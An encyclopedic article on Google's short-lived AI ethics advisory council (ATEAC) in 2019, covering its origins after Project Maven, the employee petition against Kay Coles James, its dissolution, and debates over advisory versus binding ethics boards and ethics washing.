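# Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council and its collapse in 2019

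## How the council was formed, opposed and dissolved in nine days

The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) was a panel of eight outsiders whom Google appointed to advise it on ethical questions in its work on artificial intelligence. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 and abolished it on 4 April, before it had met. In those nine days one member withdrew, and more than two thousand Google employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, who was president of the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank.

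Reporters mostly called the council an "ethics board". An ethics board is a group that an organisation sets up to promote ethical conduct in its own work. Its members can be employees or outsiders, and they can either give advice or make decisions that the organisation has agreed to follow. ATEAC fit that definition as a group of outsiders who gave advice, but Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist whom Google had appointed to it, disliked the label. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) pointed out that the members did not all need to know about ethics and were never going to control the company.

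Much of the dispute over the council was about credibility, meaning whether outsiders had reason to believe that Google's ethical promises would constrain it. Outsiders cannot observe how Google's managers decide whether to sell a face-recognition system, so they have to judge by whom the company asks for advice, whether anybody can overrule it, and whether it kept its earlier promises.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

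Google set up the council partly because of an earlier staff revolt. In April 2017 the US Department of Defense launched Project Maven, which used AI to interpret drone video, and Google became a contractor. The technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's involvement in March 2018. The next month, The New York Times reported that the technology could improve the targeting of drone strikes, and that Google employees were circulating a letter of protest to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive. "Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. They wanted Pichai to cancel the work. The Washington Times (2018) reported that they also asked Google to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

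The letter had more than 3,100 signatures by 4 April 2018 and eventually about 4,000, according to CNN's *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* (2019). Gray (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* that a number of employees had resigned by the middle of May. Google's leaders resisted at first, then said they would not renew the Pentagon contract. It ran out in March 2019, the month Google announced the council.

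In June 2018 Google also gave employees a policy, its AI Principles, a public charter on how it would develop and use AI. Nolan (2026) recalls in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the principles included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The pledge was narrower than a ban on all warfare technology, but it gave employees a written standard for judging what the company did next.

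By the spring of 2019, Google's employees had also recently organised against their managers, with some success. Late in 2018 some 20,000 of them walked out over Google's handling of sexual harassment, and the company changed some of its policies afterwards. Others objected to Dragonfly, a project to build a censored search engine for China. Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, places the council in this run of disputes.

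### The council as Google announced it

Google announced the council on Tuesday 26 March 2019 at EmTech Digital, a conference in San Francisco, and in a blog post by Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs. In the post, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote that the council would complement the internal structures through which Google applied its AI Principles. Its members would consider the hardest questions that came up under the principles, and he gave two examples, facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, which is about whether automated systems treat some groups of people worse than others. Google presented the council as a step forward in accountability, according to The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation*.

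Walker named eight members, and Google (2019) released longer biographies of them on the same day:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies privacy.
- Bubacarr Bah, an applied mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa.
- De Kai, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and a pioneer of machine translation.
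- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, a drone and automation company with business in energy and defence. She had earlier managed engineering and logistics for Global Hawk, a US military drone.
- Joanna Bryson, of the University of Bath, with degrees in both psychology and AI. She had helped to write the UK research councils' Principles of Robotics in 2010.
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, who had worked in government under both Presidents Bush.
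- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at the University of Oxford and director of its Digital Ethics Lab.
- William J. Burns, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former US deputy secretary of state.

The council's members would serve for 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. They would speak for themselves and not for their institutions, and Google encouraged them to carry general lessons into their other work. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. Some journalists overstated the council's role. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) reported that the council would write reports giving feedback on Google's AI projects, but Walker had promised only the one summary, published by Google. The council also had no veto, as Bloomberg's *Google AI Ethics Council Is Falling Apart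 After a Week* noted.

Walker did not explain how Google picked these eight people. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, criticised this omission in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, which collected comments from a dozen experts after the council ended. She thought the public discussion might have gone differently if Google had given its criteria and reasons.

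Floridi agreed to serve without knowing who the other members would be, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). Bryson remembers an email that "finally revealed" the names, but she was too busy to follow up at the time. She says Google planned for the members to "stress test" a draft policy on face recognition at their first meeting. They were to spend an entire day on it, which she estimated was at least a quarter of the total time Google expected from them.

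### From announcement to dissolution

Acquisti was the first to pull out, announcing on Twitter on Saturday 30 March that he would not be serving. "I don't believe this is the right forum for me," he wrote, adding that he remained devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI. He declined to say more to reporters. Kowitt's article on Monday dated the tweet to Sunday, but Bloomberg, CNN and MIT Technology Review all dated it to Saturday. Accounts differ on whether he resigned or never joined. Google had listed him as a member, but Acquisti said he had declined the invitation.

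On the morning of Monday 1 April, a group of employees calling themselves Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter on Medium and asked for signatures. (The Register wrongly dates the petition to 31 March.) They wanted Google to remove James, whom they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". They cited her recent tweets, including several against the Equality Act, a bill in Congress to prohibit discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. Some AI experts and activists also wanted Gibbens removed because of her company's work on drones. Google did not answer requests for comment that day from CNN, Bloomberg or Kowitt, and Heritage did not answer requests from CNN or Kowitt.

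Other members now came under pressure to explain why they were staying. City AM's *Google scraps AI ethics board after just a week* reported that Floridi had called the choice of James a "grave error" on Facebook. He did not resign. He wrote that resigning might become the only solution if he failed to make any difference, but that he wanted to try first. Bryson had also committed to staying, according to O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. James had accepted Google's invitation and wanted to serve, as she explained a week after the dissolution in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019).

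On Thursday 4 April Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council. Piper (2019) broke the story in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, and Google placed the same announcement as an editor's note above Walker's original post. The petition's organisers had written "ATEAC is over, and we did this together" on Twitter by 23:11 UTC, just after 4 p.m. in California, judging by the timestamp in the report by Common Dreams (2019).

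Acquisti is the only member on record as having withdrawn, although some accounts, such as Futurism's, reported that panelists were starting to resign. Futurism also wrote that the council "only met four times per year", but those meetings were only planned, and Google dissolved the council a few weeks before the first.

### How many people signed

News reports give at least six different totals for the petition's signatures. Most of the differences come from when the signatures were counted and whether the total included outside supporters as well as employees.

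| Time of count | Google employees | Others | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April, late morning | over 500 | no figure | Bloomberg |
| 1 April, midday | over 900 | "dozens" | CNN |
| 1 April, 5:30 pm US Eastern time | 855 | 143 | MIT Technology Review |
| 2 April, end of the day | over 1,600 | no figure | The Verge |
| 4 April, just after the dissolution | over 2,300 | over 300 | The Register |
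| 5 April | nearly 2,500 | over 300 | Common Dreams |

CNN's figure of over 900 employees probably included outsiders, since the number of employees should not have fallen to 855 during an afternoon when people were signing. MIT Technology Review's counts of the two groups add up to 998, which would fit a combined total somewhat above 900 earlier in the day. The magazine's count is better in any case because it separates the groups and gives a time, although the editors had to correct an earlier version of the article that gave the number of employees who had signed as only seven.

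The figures for 2 April and 4 April come from the organisers. A few days after the dissolution, O'Brien and Lerman reported for the Associated Press that more than 2,400 employees had signed, which is consistent with the organisers' figures. James wrote of more than 2,500 signatures, which is about right if she was counting people outside the company as well as employees. Between 2,300 and 2,500 employees probably signed, along with a little over 300 academics, activists and others from outside the company.

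The petition against the council had far fewer signers than the roughly 4,000 who had opposed Project Maven, and a small fraction of the 20,000 who had walked out in 2018. Yet Google dissolved the council three days after the petition, whereas the Maven protest went on for months before the company promised to let the contract lapse. The size of the protest therefore cannot fully explain the speed of the decision, and Google gave only a very short account of it.

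### Google's closing statement

In a three-sentence statement on 4 April, Google said that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted", so it was ending the council and starting over. It said it would continue to be responsible in its work on AI and would "find different ways of getting outside opinions".

Google did not say what it meant by "the current environment", which could refer to the petition, Acquisti's withdrawal, the pressure on the remaining members, or the wider political fight over whether technology companies treat conservatives fairly. It did not name James in its statement. The petitioners had asked only for her removal. Google did not explain why it closed the council instead of removing her and keeping the other six members, or defending its choice and continuing with all seven. It also set no date for a replacement and did not describe what form one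 might take.

Bryson had been waiting to see which of the two Google would choose. "People told me Google would actually just bail, but I found that incredible," she wrote on Twitter the next day, conceding that those who had called her naive were right. The council was going to spend its first day on a draft policy on face recognition. She presumed that Google still had the draft, untested by anyone outside the company.

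## Who should advise: expertise, political balance and affected groups

The dispute over Kay Coles James was partly about who was qualified to test a draft like that. An adviser might deserve a seat because she has useful knowledge, holds opinions the company would otherwise not hear, or can speak for people the technology may harm. Google cited expertise and viewpoint diversity, meaning a range of political and moral opinions among the members. The petitioners were concerned mainly with the people at risk. Because the two sides stressed different reasons, each could find the other's conclusion absurd, and Google had not said publicly how it weighed them.

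### What Google was looking for

Bryson says people at Google gave her four criteria for the council's members. They wanted advisers who knew about things Google did not know or do in-house, and who differed from one another across broad spectrums. The advisers also had to be forceful and critical, saying exactly what they thought, yet able to sit at a table, listen, and change their minds when they learned something new. After the row started, Bryson spoke to every member she did not already know, or to somebody in that member's field, and concluded that Google had put together exactly the council it wanted.

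Google wanted a diverse panel, but Bryson's contacts told her that it did not intend any member to represent a particular class of people, because the company did not believe in binaries. These criteria are sensible for choosing people to find flaws in a policy, but they do not require any member to belong to, or answer to, the groups the policy might affect.

James fits some of the criteria better than others. In its biography of her, Google cited long experience in public policy at the local, state and federal levels but mentioned no work on technology. This omission cannot by itself explain the reaction to her, because William Burns's biography covered a career in diplomacy and did not mention technology either, yet his appointment caused no comparable protest.

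Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics and emerging sciences group at Cal Poly, a Californian university, criticised the council's expertise on grounds unrelated to James's politics. He told MIT Technology Review that the council looked like a list of "some important people we know", with only one philosopher (Floridi) on it. He argued that an AI law council with only one lawyer would raise serious red flags, even if the other members all worked on matters of legal importance. Bryson's answer is that Google wanted the members to know as many different things as possible. But Google called the AI Principles an ethical charter and asked the council to consider the hardest problems that arose under them, so it is hard to see why the council should have had as few people trained in ethics as in diplomacy. Lin was a little harsh in not counting Bryson, who had worked on and off in AI ethics since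 1996, but he was asking for professional training in the subject.

### The petition's argument

The petitioners did not argue about professional training. Their letter, which Gizmodo reprinted in full, comes down to this:

1. AI does most harm to people who are already marginalised.
2. James opposes the protection of those people.
3. By giving her a seat, Google endorses her views as valid input to its decisions.
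4. Google must therefore remove her.

To support their claim about harm, the petitioners mentioned AI that does not recognise trans people or "see" women of colour, and AI that police and governments use to watch people and profile immigrants. They gave no figures. PinkNews' *Google appoints ‘transphobic’ conservative to AI ethics board* (2019) gave specific cases. In 2017 Google's language software gave negative scores to phrases such as "I'm homosexual". Amazon scrapped a recruitment tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", and the American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's face recognition was biased against people of colour. These few cases show that the people the petitioners named had a particular stake in face recognition and fairness, the two subjects Google had announced for the council, which is nearly enough to support the argument. They do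 not establish that marginalised people suffer most of AI's harms, which nobody in the dispute tried to measure.

James tweeted her opinions on trans people in the week before Google announced the council. On 20 March, writing about a United Nations commission on women, she warned of people who would "change the definition of women to include men". The next day she wrote that the Equality Act "would open every female bathroom and sports team to biological males". The Heritage Foundation was also campaigning against the bill. It published an article warning that the bill would "enable sexual assault", according to Gay City News' *Google Employees Slam Heritage Foundation Prez’s New Role*. In *Equality Act Would Create Inequality for Women*, James's colleague Emilie Kao (2019) argued that being female is a biological fact and that the bill would deprive women of privacy and sporting prizes.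 Kao also wrote that people who identify as transgender deserve dignity, respect and compassion.

James had once tweeted that thousands of "illegal aliens, dangerous criminals, drug smugglers and sex traffickers" were crossing the border every day. In a Heritage Foundation statement of 15 February 2019, she described caravans of migrants who meant to enter illegally or exploit "our broken asylum system", and called President Trump's declaration of a national emergency at the border constitutional but a dangerous precedent. Six weeks after the council ended, the foundation published a piece in which she praised Trump's new immigration plan and called America "a beacon of hope to the world".

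So the petitioners were right that James opposed a law protecting LGBTQ people from discrimination and that she did not accept trans women as women. "Anti-immigrant" is harder to justify. She was hostile to illegal immigration and the asylum system, and she put migrants in the same sentence as traffickers, but she did not oppose legal immigration in these statements. One employee who helped draft the letter went further and told MIT Technology Review that James "denies trans people exist". She had not said that in the tweets the press quoted, unless calling trans women men amounts to the same thing.

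James rejected all the labels. She found "bigot" an odd word for a 69-year-old black woman who had grown up fighting segregation. In 1961, at 12, she was one of two dozen black children who integrated a white junior high school in Richmond, Virginia, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She wrote that the Google employees' hostility reminded her of that treatment. But her childhood experience doesn't rebut a charge about the Equality Act, and she doesn't discuss the bill or the tweets in her article. She mentions only what the other members "might see as the contradiction" between her policy views and her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family". She regretted that they would never get to question her about it, which is a fair complaint, since the council ended before they could.

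The claim about endorsement is weaker. The petitioners wrote that Google "elevates and endorses her views, implying that hers is a valid perspective", and this runs two things together. A company that appoints eight people who disagree with one another cannot be agreeing with all of them. It does imply that each of them is worth hearing, but Google's side was happy to grant that. According to the petitioners, the person who took credit for appointing James said she was there to ensure "diversity of thought". They called this a weaponisation of the language of diversity. (Only the petitioners reported the remark. In public, Google promised "diverse perspectives" and did not defend James by name.)

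The two sides therefore disagreed about whether Google had anything to learn from James about how machines should treat trans people or immigrants. Floridi thought it did not. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* reproduced a statement in which he wrote that Google had "misjudged what it means to have representative views" and that asking for her advice sent the wrong message about the whole project. His objection is better than the petition's because it does not require that Google agree with James, only that outsiders would draw conclusions about the council from her presence on it.

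Someone could reject James's views without wanting her removed, since she would have been one adviser among eight. Sam Gregory, programme director at the human rights organisation Witness, wanted companies to base their ethics boards on international human rights law and to exclude any person or group with a record of being discriminatory or abusive. That rule would apply regardless of who else was on the board, but Google would still have had to decide whether campaigning against the Equality Act was discriminatory, and Americans disagreed about that much as they disagreed about James.

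### Speaking for the people at risk

Removing James would not have put anyone from the groups at risk on the council. The petitioners wanted "representatives from vulnerable communities" at the centre of decision-making, but none of the eight biographies mentions work on behalf of trans people or immigrants. Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google employee who co-founded Trans@Google and signed the letter, told Kowitt that staff had been asking the company to involve marginalised people and employees in its discussions of AI, but that Google had done the opposite.

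Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League and another signatory, told MIT Technology Review that companies should consult "experts on their own lived experiences" as well as traditional experts, and that Google should pay communities to review its products and services. Her argument is about knowledge as much as fairness, since someone whom a camera has repeatedly failed to recognise may know things about the failure that its developers have missed. Google had told Bryson that it wanted people who knew things it did not.

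James made a claim of this kind for conservatives. She wanted to offer her perspective and test it on people who might disagree, but she also wrote that Heritage relied on Google search and YouTube to reach its audience and worried about reports that Google suppressed conservative voices. The invitation had reassured her that Google meant to treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly. She gave no example of suppression, but if it was happening, conservatives were among the people Google's technology was harming.

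James's defenders also cited her identity. The Heritage Foundation's *Google Caves to the Intolerant Left, Betraying Its Own Ideals* (2019) called her perspective as a black conservative woman distinctive in male-dominated Silicon Valley. Kelsey Piper (2019), in *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*, noted that James and Gibbens, the two members whom petitioners wanted removed, were two of the council's three women. But belonging to a group does not give anyone a mandate to speak for it, and this applies as much to James and black women as it would have to anyone Google picked to speak for trans people.

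### Whether another conservative would have passed

The same Heritage article claimed that "even one conservative was too much" for Google's employees. The employee who spoke to MIT Technology Review had already denied this, saying that James was more than a conservative voice and citing her positions on trans people, immigration and climate change.

The letter supports the employee's point. The petitioners objected to particular views and did not mention James's party or her economics. A conservative who wanted lower taxes and less regulation, and had said nothing against trans people or immigrants, would have met their standard. Some people on the left would have failed it, such as the radical feminists who had joined Heritage in opposing the Equality Act. Townhall's *Unusual Allies Oppose Democrats' Equality Act* (2019) described this alliance that February.

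Mike Gonzalez (2019), who worked for James at Heritage, nevertheless had a point in *Heritage Foundation President Unfairly Targeted by Google*. He complained that the petitioners' evidence consisted of three tweets, and wrote that James held "traditional conservative views" that the executive branch and a majority of the Senate shared. He did not show that they agreed with her on any particular issue. But opposing the Equality Act and wanting a tougher border were ordinary positions for a Republican politician in 2019, and a rule against them would have excluded most of the people whom Republicans would accept as speaking for them. The petitioners could reasonably think such a rule was justified, but it would still have left the council with little political balance.

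James was also less extreme than some others in her movement. In an August 2024 postscript, Bryson quoted an account of how Trump's allies had criticised Heritage under James. Kevin Roberts, whom Heritage announced as James's successor in 2021, said he saw its role as "institutionalizing Trumpism".

### The objection to Dyan Gibbens

Critics of Gibbens worried instead about military work. Less than a year after promising to let the Project Maven contract lapse, Google had appointed the head of a drone company with defence business to advise it. Vox wrote, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that her inclusion "reopened old divisions in the company". The Register's *Google plonks right-wing think tanker and defence drone mogul on AI ethics* (2019) called the appointment "cringe-inducing" at the very least.

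Gibbens's expertise gave her a much better claim to a seat than James had. Her graduate research covered drones, computer vision and machine learning, and in 2018 she had started a foundation for human-centred AI and digital ethics. Google had promised not to build AI for weapons, and someone who has managed the engineering of a military drone is well placed to say which projects come close to breaking that promise. She might also have had a commercial interest in seeing the promise interpreted loosely. Google could have dealt with that by publishing members' interests and excusing Gibbens from some discussions, but no such arrangement would have satisfied the people who objected to James.

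### Whether Google chose James to please Republicans

Many observers assumed that Google had picked James for political reasons. On the day of the announcement, The Verge wrote that the selection seemed aimed partly at the Republican Party, and perhaps at influencing future AI laws. This is an inference, as nobody involved in the choice has confirmed it.

The best evidence comes from Bryson, who tweeted on 26 March that she had challenged Google before about some of its associations, and that its people said they needed diversity "to be convincing to society broadly, e.g. the GOP", meaning the Republican Party. She was describing earlier conversations and did not say that they concerned James. Some Google employees also defended the appointment to colleagues as a shrewd political move. They thought the council was probably "a political creation" that needed conservative input, The Verge reported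 from sources inside the company, but they seem to have been guessing.

Pichai met President Trump at about the time Google announced the council, and Trump tweeted afterwards that they had discussed "political fairness". MIT Technology Review took this as a sign that Google may have designed the council to appease its critics on the right. However, Trump did not mention the council, and Google must have invited its members before the meeting. Google's general wish to avoid trouble with conservatives is better documented. Kent Walker, who announced the council, had advised staff early in the Trump presidency not to upset Trump's strategist Steve Bannon or the right-wing site Breitbart, according to the Wired article *Three Years of Misery Inside Google*. Google was also a major sponsor of CPAC, a conservative conference, in 2018, though it did not contribute in 2019.

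James herself seems to have expected some political exchange. After the council ended, she asked how Google could "now expect conservatives to defend it against anti-business policies". Together, this evidence makes it likely that Google cared how the council would look to Republicans. James could still have had something to contribute. A policy on face recognition will work badly if half the country distrusts it, so a company could want a prominent conservative on its panel to help it make better policy as well as for political reasons.

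Meta took on a conservative adviser in 2025 as part of a legal settlement. Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, had sued the company that April because its chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, as Fortune (2025) reported. He became a consultant to Meta, working with its product policy team on political bias and on false statements by its AI, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. PinkNews' *Meta appoints notorious anti-LGBTQ+ conspiracy theorist Robby Starbuck as AI bias advisor* (2025) objected to him much as the petitioners had objected to James. Unlike James, Starbuck could show that an AI system had wronged him. But Google had placed James among seven people who were likely to argue with her, and Meta announced no such panel around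 Starbuck.

### Staying or leaving

The members had to decide whether to serve with James. Acquisti left, saying only that the council was not the right forum for his work. He never mentioned James, so the idea that he left because of her is a natural guess.

Floridi agreed with the petitioners that Google should remove James, and had personally recommended it, but he stayed on the council. He hoped she would resign. In a post that The Register quoted, he wrote that since Google had also asked for his advice, he would double his efforts and support "the voice of reason and knowledge".

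Bryson defended taking part more firmly. When the University of Bath announced her appointment, she said she was honoured but also concerned about the challenges. Asked on Twitter about serving with James, she answered, "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people." She never said whom she meant. She reasoned that any member lends a company some respectability, but that joining is worthwhile if the good done by the member's knowledge outweighs the harm of lending her name. She judged that her own knowledge was "more useful than my level of fame is validating". She told The Register that bullying and shunning were not solutions, and that she would have tried to win James over in meetings. She also thought it at least slightly possible that appointing James had been the "least worst option" for a company that wanted global influence on the issue.

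Google made these decisions harder than necessary by telling Floridi and Bryson so late who the other members were. Ellen Pao, the founder of Project Include, which works on diversity in technology companies, called this a huge mistake. She also put some of the blame on the members, since people can often change a group's make-up by asking about it before they join. If Floridi had seen the list in time, he could have objected to James privately, before Google announced her name and when the company could still have changed the list easily.

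Both people who argued for staying were counting on some influence over Google, though Bryson, at least, did not expect much. On the day Google announced the council, she tweeted, "I doubt I can secure anything against a $1T company."

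## What an advisory council can and cannot decide

Bryson was realistic about the position Google had given her. ATEAC had advisory power, so it had a right to be heard but could not block or delay a decision. A body with binding power can make decisions that the company has agreed in advance to follow.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) explains how a company can give outsiders binding power. The board becomes a separate legal entity, and the company signs a contract to accept its decisions. If the company ignores a decision, it breaks the contract and may owe a penalty, but the board cannot force it to comply. The contract can also leave the directors a way to override the board. The paper found only one board with binding power, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it through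 a trust, several years in advance, which makes it harder for the company to punish an unwelcome ruling by withholding money.

ATEAC had none of this, but a council can influence a company's decisions without the power to make them. Its members may know something the company doesn't, or they may be able to embarrass the company by publishing their advice or resigning. Only one piece of planned work is available for testing these possibilities in ATEAC's case.

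### A day spent on face recognition

The council was to spend its entire first meeting on a "stress test" of Google's draft policy on face recognition. In December 2018, Google had said that its cloud business would not yet offer a general-purpose face recognition API, which would let customers build the technology into their own software. Engadget's *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018) reported that the company first wanted to work through "important technology and policy questions". IAPP's *Google's cloud business to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition tech* pointed out that Walker did not say what the questions were, or whether Google would refuse to sell to the police and the armed forces. The draft policy presumably answered some of these questions.

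A good critic could have improved such a draft in a day. Bryson wanted to ask whether the policy covered only faces, since software can also learn about people from their posture, speech and laughter, the way they use a pen on a tablet, or what they write. If the draft left these out, a customer could comply fully and still do much of the surveillance it was supposed to prevent. The council would not have needed a veto to convince Google of this. Among the other members, Gibbens knew how military customers work, and Burns could have said what a foreign government might do with an exception for national security.

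A review of this kind did affect a Google product later that year. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit, assessed a system for recognising celebrities, and *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (BSR, 2019) says that Google built BSR's recommendations into key parts of the product. Google Cloud also says that BSR played an essential role in shaping the system's capabilities and the policies around it. Both organisations were describing their own work, which is a reason for some scepticism. BSR also worked alongside the product team, whereas ATEAC would have had one day to consider a document.

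The council could not have decided whether Google adopted the improved policy, or how it applied the policy when a large customer wanted an exception. Google's *AI Principles review process* assigns those decisions to people inside the company. Reviewers decide whether to pursue a project and consult outside advisers "if necessary". If the decision might affect several products, a council of senior executives takes over. The advisory council's members would also have depended on Google for information. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can withhold information from an outside board, intentionally or not, or bury it in long documents.

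Google had also made its most important decision on the subject before it appointed the council. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the decision not to release a general-purpose system to 2018, and says Google made it "despite potential business opportunities". ATEAC would still have had a useful job advising on smaller, later questions, such as the conditions under which Google might start selling one.

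The members might have had more influence over what they discussed. On the day of the announcement, Walker said Google wanted to "sit down with the council and see what agenda they want to set" (The Japan Times, 2019). Google had already filled the agenda for the first of the four meetings, so the members could have set it for at most three.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics suspected that Google wanted the council mainly for show. The usual name for this is ethics washing, which means using ethical language or bodies to look responsible, or to avoid regulation, without changing what the company does. Nobody set out the case against ATEAC step by step, but the critics' complaints add up to this argument:

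1. The council had no veto over anything Google did.
2. Its members were unpaid and would meet four times, which is too little to understand Google's AI work.
3. Google did not publish its criteria for choosing them.
4. Google had no duty to answer their advice.
5. Google could nevertheless cite the council as evidence that it took ethics seriously.
6. So the council could improve Google's reputation without restraining its conduct.

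Piper called a seat on the council "an unpaid, toothless position" and argued that four meetings were too few for anyone to clearly understand everything Google was doing, let alone give nuanced guidance on it. Meg Leta Jones, who teaches communication and technology at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that ethics boards are "nobody's day job". She thought they provide insight at best and cover at worst.

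The premise about pay is the weakest, because paying advisers gives a company influence over them, and an unpaid adviser can resign without losing income, as Acquisti did. The number of meetings is a serious problem if the council's job was to oversee all of Google's AI work, but not if its job was to examine a few hard policies in day-long meetings. Google never made clear which it intended. The most damaging premise is that Google had no duty to respond to the council's advice. If the members had told Google not to sell to the police and it had done so anyway, outsiders might never have learned that anyone had objected. The summary Google planned to publish would not have had to say what the company did about the advice.

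The argument is only that the council *could* have worked this way. To show that it was ethics washing, you would have to show that Google's conduct would have stayed the same, and the council did not last long enough for anyone to find out. Google's choice of outspoken advisers is also some evidence against bad faith, since a company that only wanted approval would do better to choose quieter people. Bryson and Floridi were both discussing the council's problems on social media within days, before they had given Google any advice.

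### What the critics wanted instead

The proposed remedies differ in how much power Google would have had to give up. Piper asked it to give up little. She wanted a board that met more often, involved more of the people with a stake in the outcome, and made specific recommendations in public. Google would then say whether it had followed them, and why. The board would still be advisory, because Google could reject every recommendation as long as it did so openly.

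Three of the experts who spoke to MIT Technology Review wanted a board with real authority. Rashida Richardson, director of policy research at the AI Now Institute, said that ethics boards need "real oversight authority" and public accountability. She also wanted companies to disclose how they choose members and what the boards are responsible for, so that the public can tell whether a board gives a company moral guidance or merely approves its decisions. Gregory thought the board must be able to say no to projects, and that Google should make this clear from the start. Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, wanted the board to have "clear and robust institutional powers". He also wanted transparent standards for the board itself, so that it did not become part of an "ethics-washing machine".

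Selinger also had a worry that a veto alone would not remove. People in universities, civil society and technology companies had told him that the AI Principles looked good on paper but were flexible enough for Google to interpret them to fit all its long-term plans for growth. A board that enforces vague rules has to decide what they mean, and it will face pressure to decide in the company's favour.

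Raicu complained that the council would work too slowly. Google's engineers develop software in short cycles and revise it constantly, so she thought they needed ethical advice at a similar pace. Four meetings a year were unlikely to change a product's direction. A council with a veto would have the same problem, because if it met once a quarter it would either delay everything or miss most of what it was supposed to judge.

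A veto would also have made the dispute over the council's membership worse. Thousands of people objected to giving James one of eight seats on a panel that could decide nothing. Power to stop products would have given her opponents more reason to want her removed and conservatives more reason to want her to stay. Piper's proposal avoids most of this problem. It would have let outsiders see which advice Google rejected while taking very little control away from the company, though it would not have guaranteed good decisions.

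Adam Greenfield, a writer on technology, could not imagine a recommendation from any such panel stopping a company from doing what the market demands. Google did hold back face recognition in 2018, and it says it gave up business by doing so. This is some evidence that a company can resist the market, but Google made the decision without the council, so it doesn't show that advisers could restrain the company, which is what Greenfield doubted.

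### Bryson's reply

Bryson's objection to the label "ethics board" is also a reply to these critics. If nobody meant the council to control Google, much of their criticism was of something the company had never proposed.

Bryson's reply is a fair one to anyone who faulted the council simply for being advisory. Companies often take advice from people who have no power over them, and a lawyer is useful even though her client can ignore her. But the ethics-washing argument starts from the council's lack of control, which Bryson accepts. To answer it, she needs to show that the council's advice would have made a difference.

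She does offer some evidence for this, from questioning people at Google after it ended the council to find out whether losing it mattered. She asked who they thought she was and what they thought she could have done, because she knew more about herself than about anything else she could test them on. She came to believe that the council would have given the policy an excellent stress test, and might even have reached a consensus for Google to act on. The people she spoke to seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what face recognition could do.

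The test is clever, and it is some evidence that the staff who dealt with Bryson wanted honest advice. It is weaker evidence about the executives who would have had to act on that advice, and Google abolished the whole council within nine days when it became a nuisance. Bryson also claimed that everyone, especially people in disadvantaged communities, would be less safe the next month than if the council had met. That would be true only if the draft had a serious flaw that the members would have found and Google would have fixed almost at once. She hadn't seen how Google responded to any advice, so she couldn't have known this.

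Her reply also leaves out how Google presented the council to the public. Google called it a step forward in accountability, which means having to answer to someone. If Google had accurately described ATEAC as eight knowledgeable people who would criticise its drafts, people would have had much less to complain about.

### What Google left unsettled

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five questions, and the table applies them to ATEAC.

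| Design question | What is known about ATEAC | What Google did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| What are its responsibilities? | To discuss hard cases under the AI Principles and make recommendations | Which decisions it would see, and whether it would see them before a launch |
| What is its legal structure? | A panel of outsiders serving as individuals for 2019 | Any charter or contract, and whom in Google the panel would report to |
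| Who sits on it? | Eight people; unpaid, according to Piper | Selection criteria, and rules for removing or replacing members |
| How does it make decisions, and do they bind? | By discussion, with no veto | Voting rules, how members could record dissent, and any duty to respond |
| What resources does it have? | Four meetings | Budget, staff, and access to internal documents or outside experts |

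Some of these gaps would have mattered only once the council began work, but the lack of rules for removing members mattered within a week. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company remove a member only for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and only by a special majority. They also suggest that a formation committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members. Google had announced neither arrangement. When the petitioners demanded James's removal, Google had no published standard for judging the demand, so either keeping or removing her would have seemed like taking a side in American politics.

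The paper suggests that boards with binding power are probably more effective and make a company's commitment more credible, but that few companies would accept one. This is a reasonable guess, but there was only one binding board to examine. That board rules on social media posts, and decisions about posts are much easier to reverse than the release of an AI system.

### Three other advisory bodies

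Google had set up an outside council before. In 2014 the European Court of Justice gave people in the European Union the right to ask search engines to remove links to information about them that was "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant". Google appointed ten people to advise it on how to comply, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi Appointed to Google's Advisory Council* (2014). The members included Floridi, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, and two of Google's own leaders, chairman Eric Schmidt and chief legal officer David Drummond. The council planned public consultations across Europe for that autumn and finished its work.

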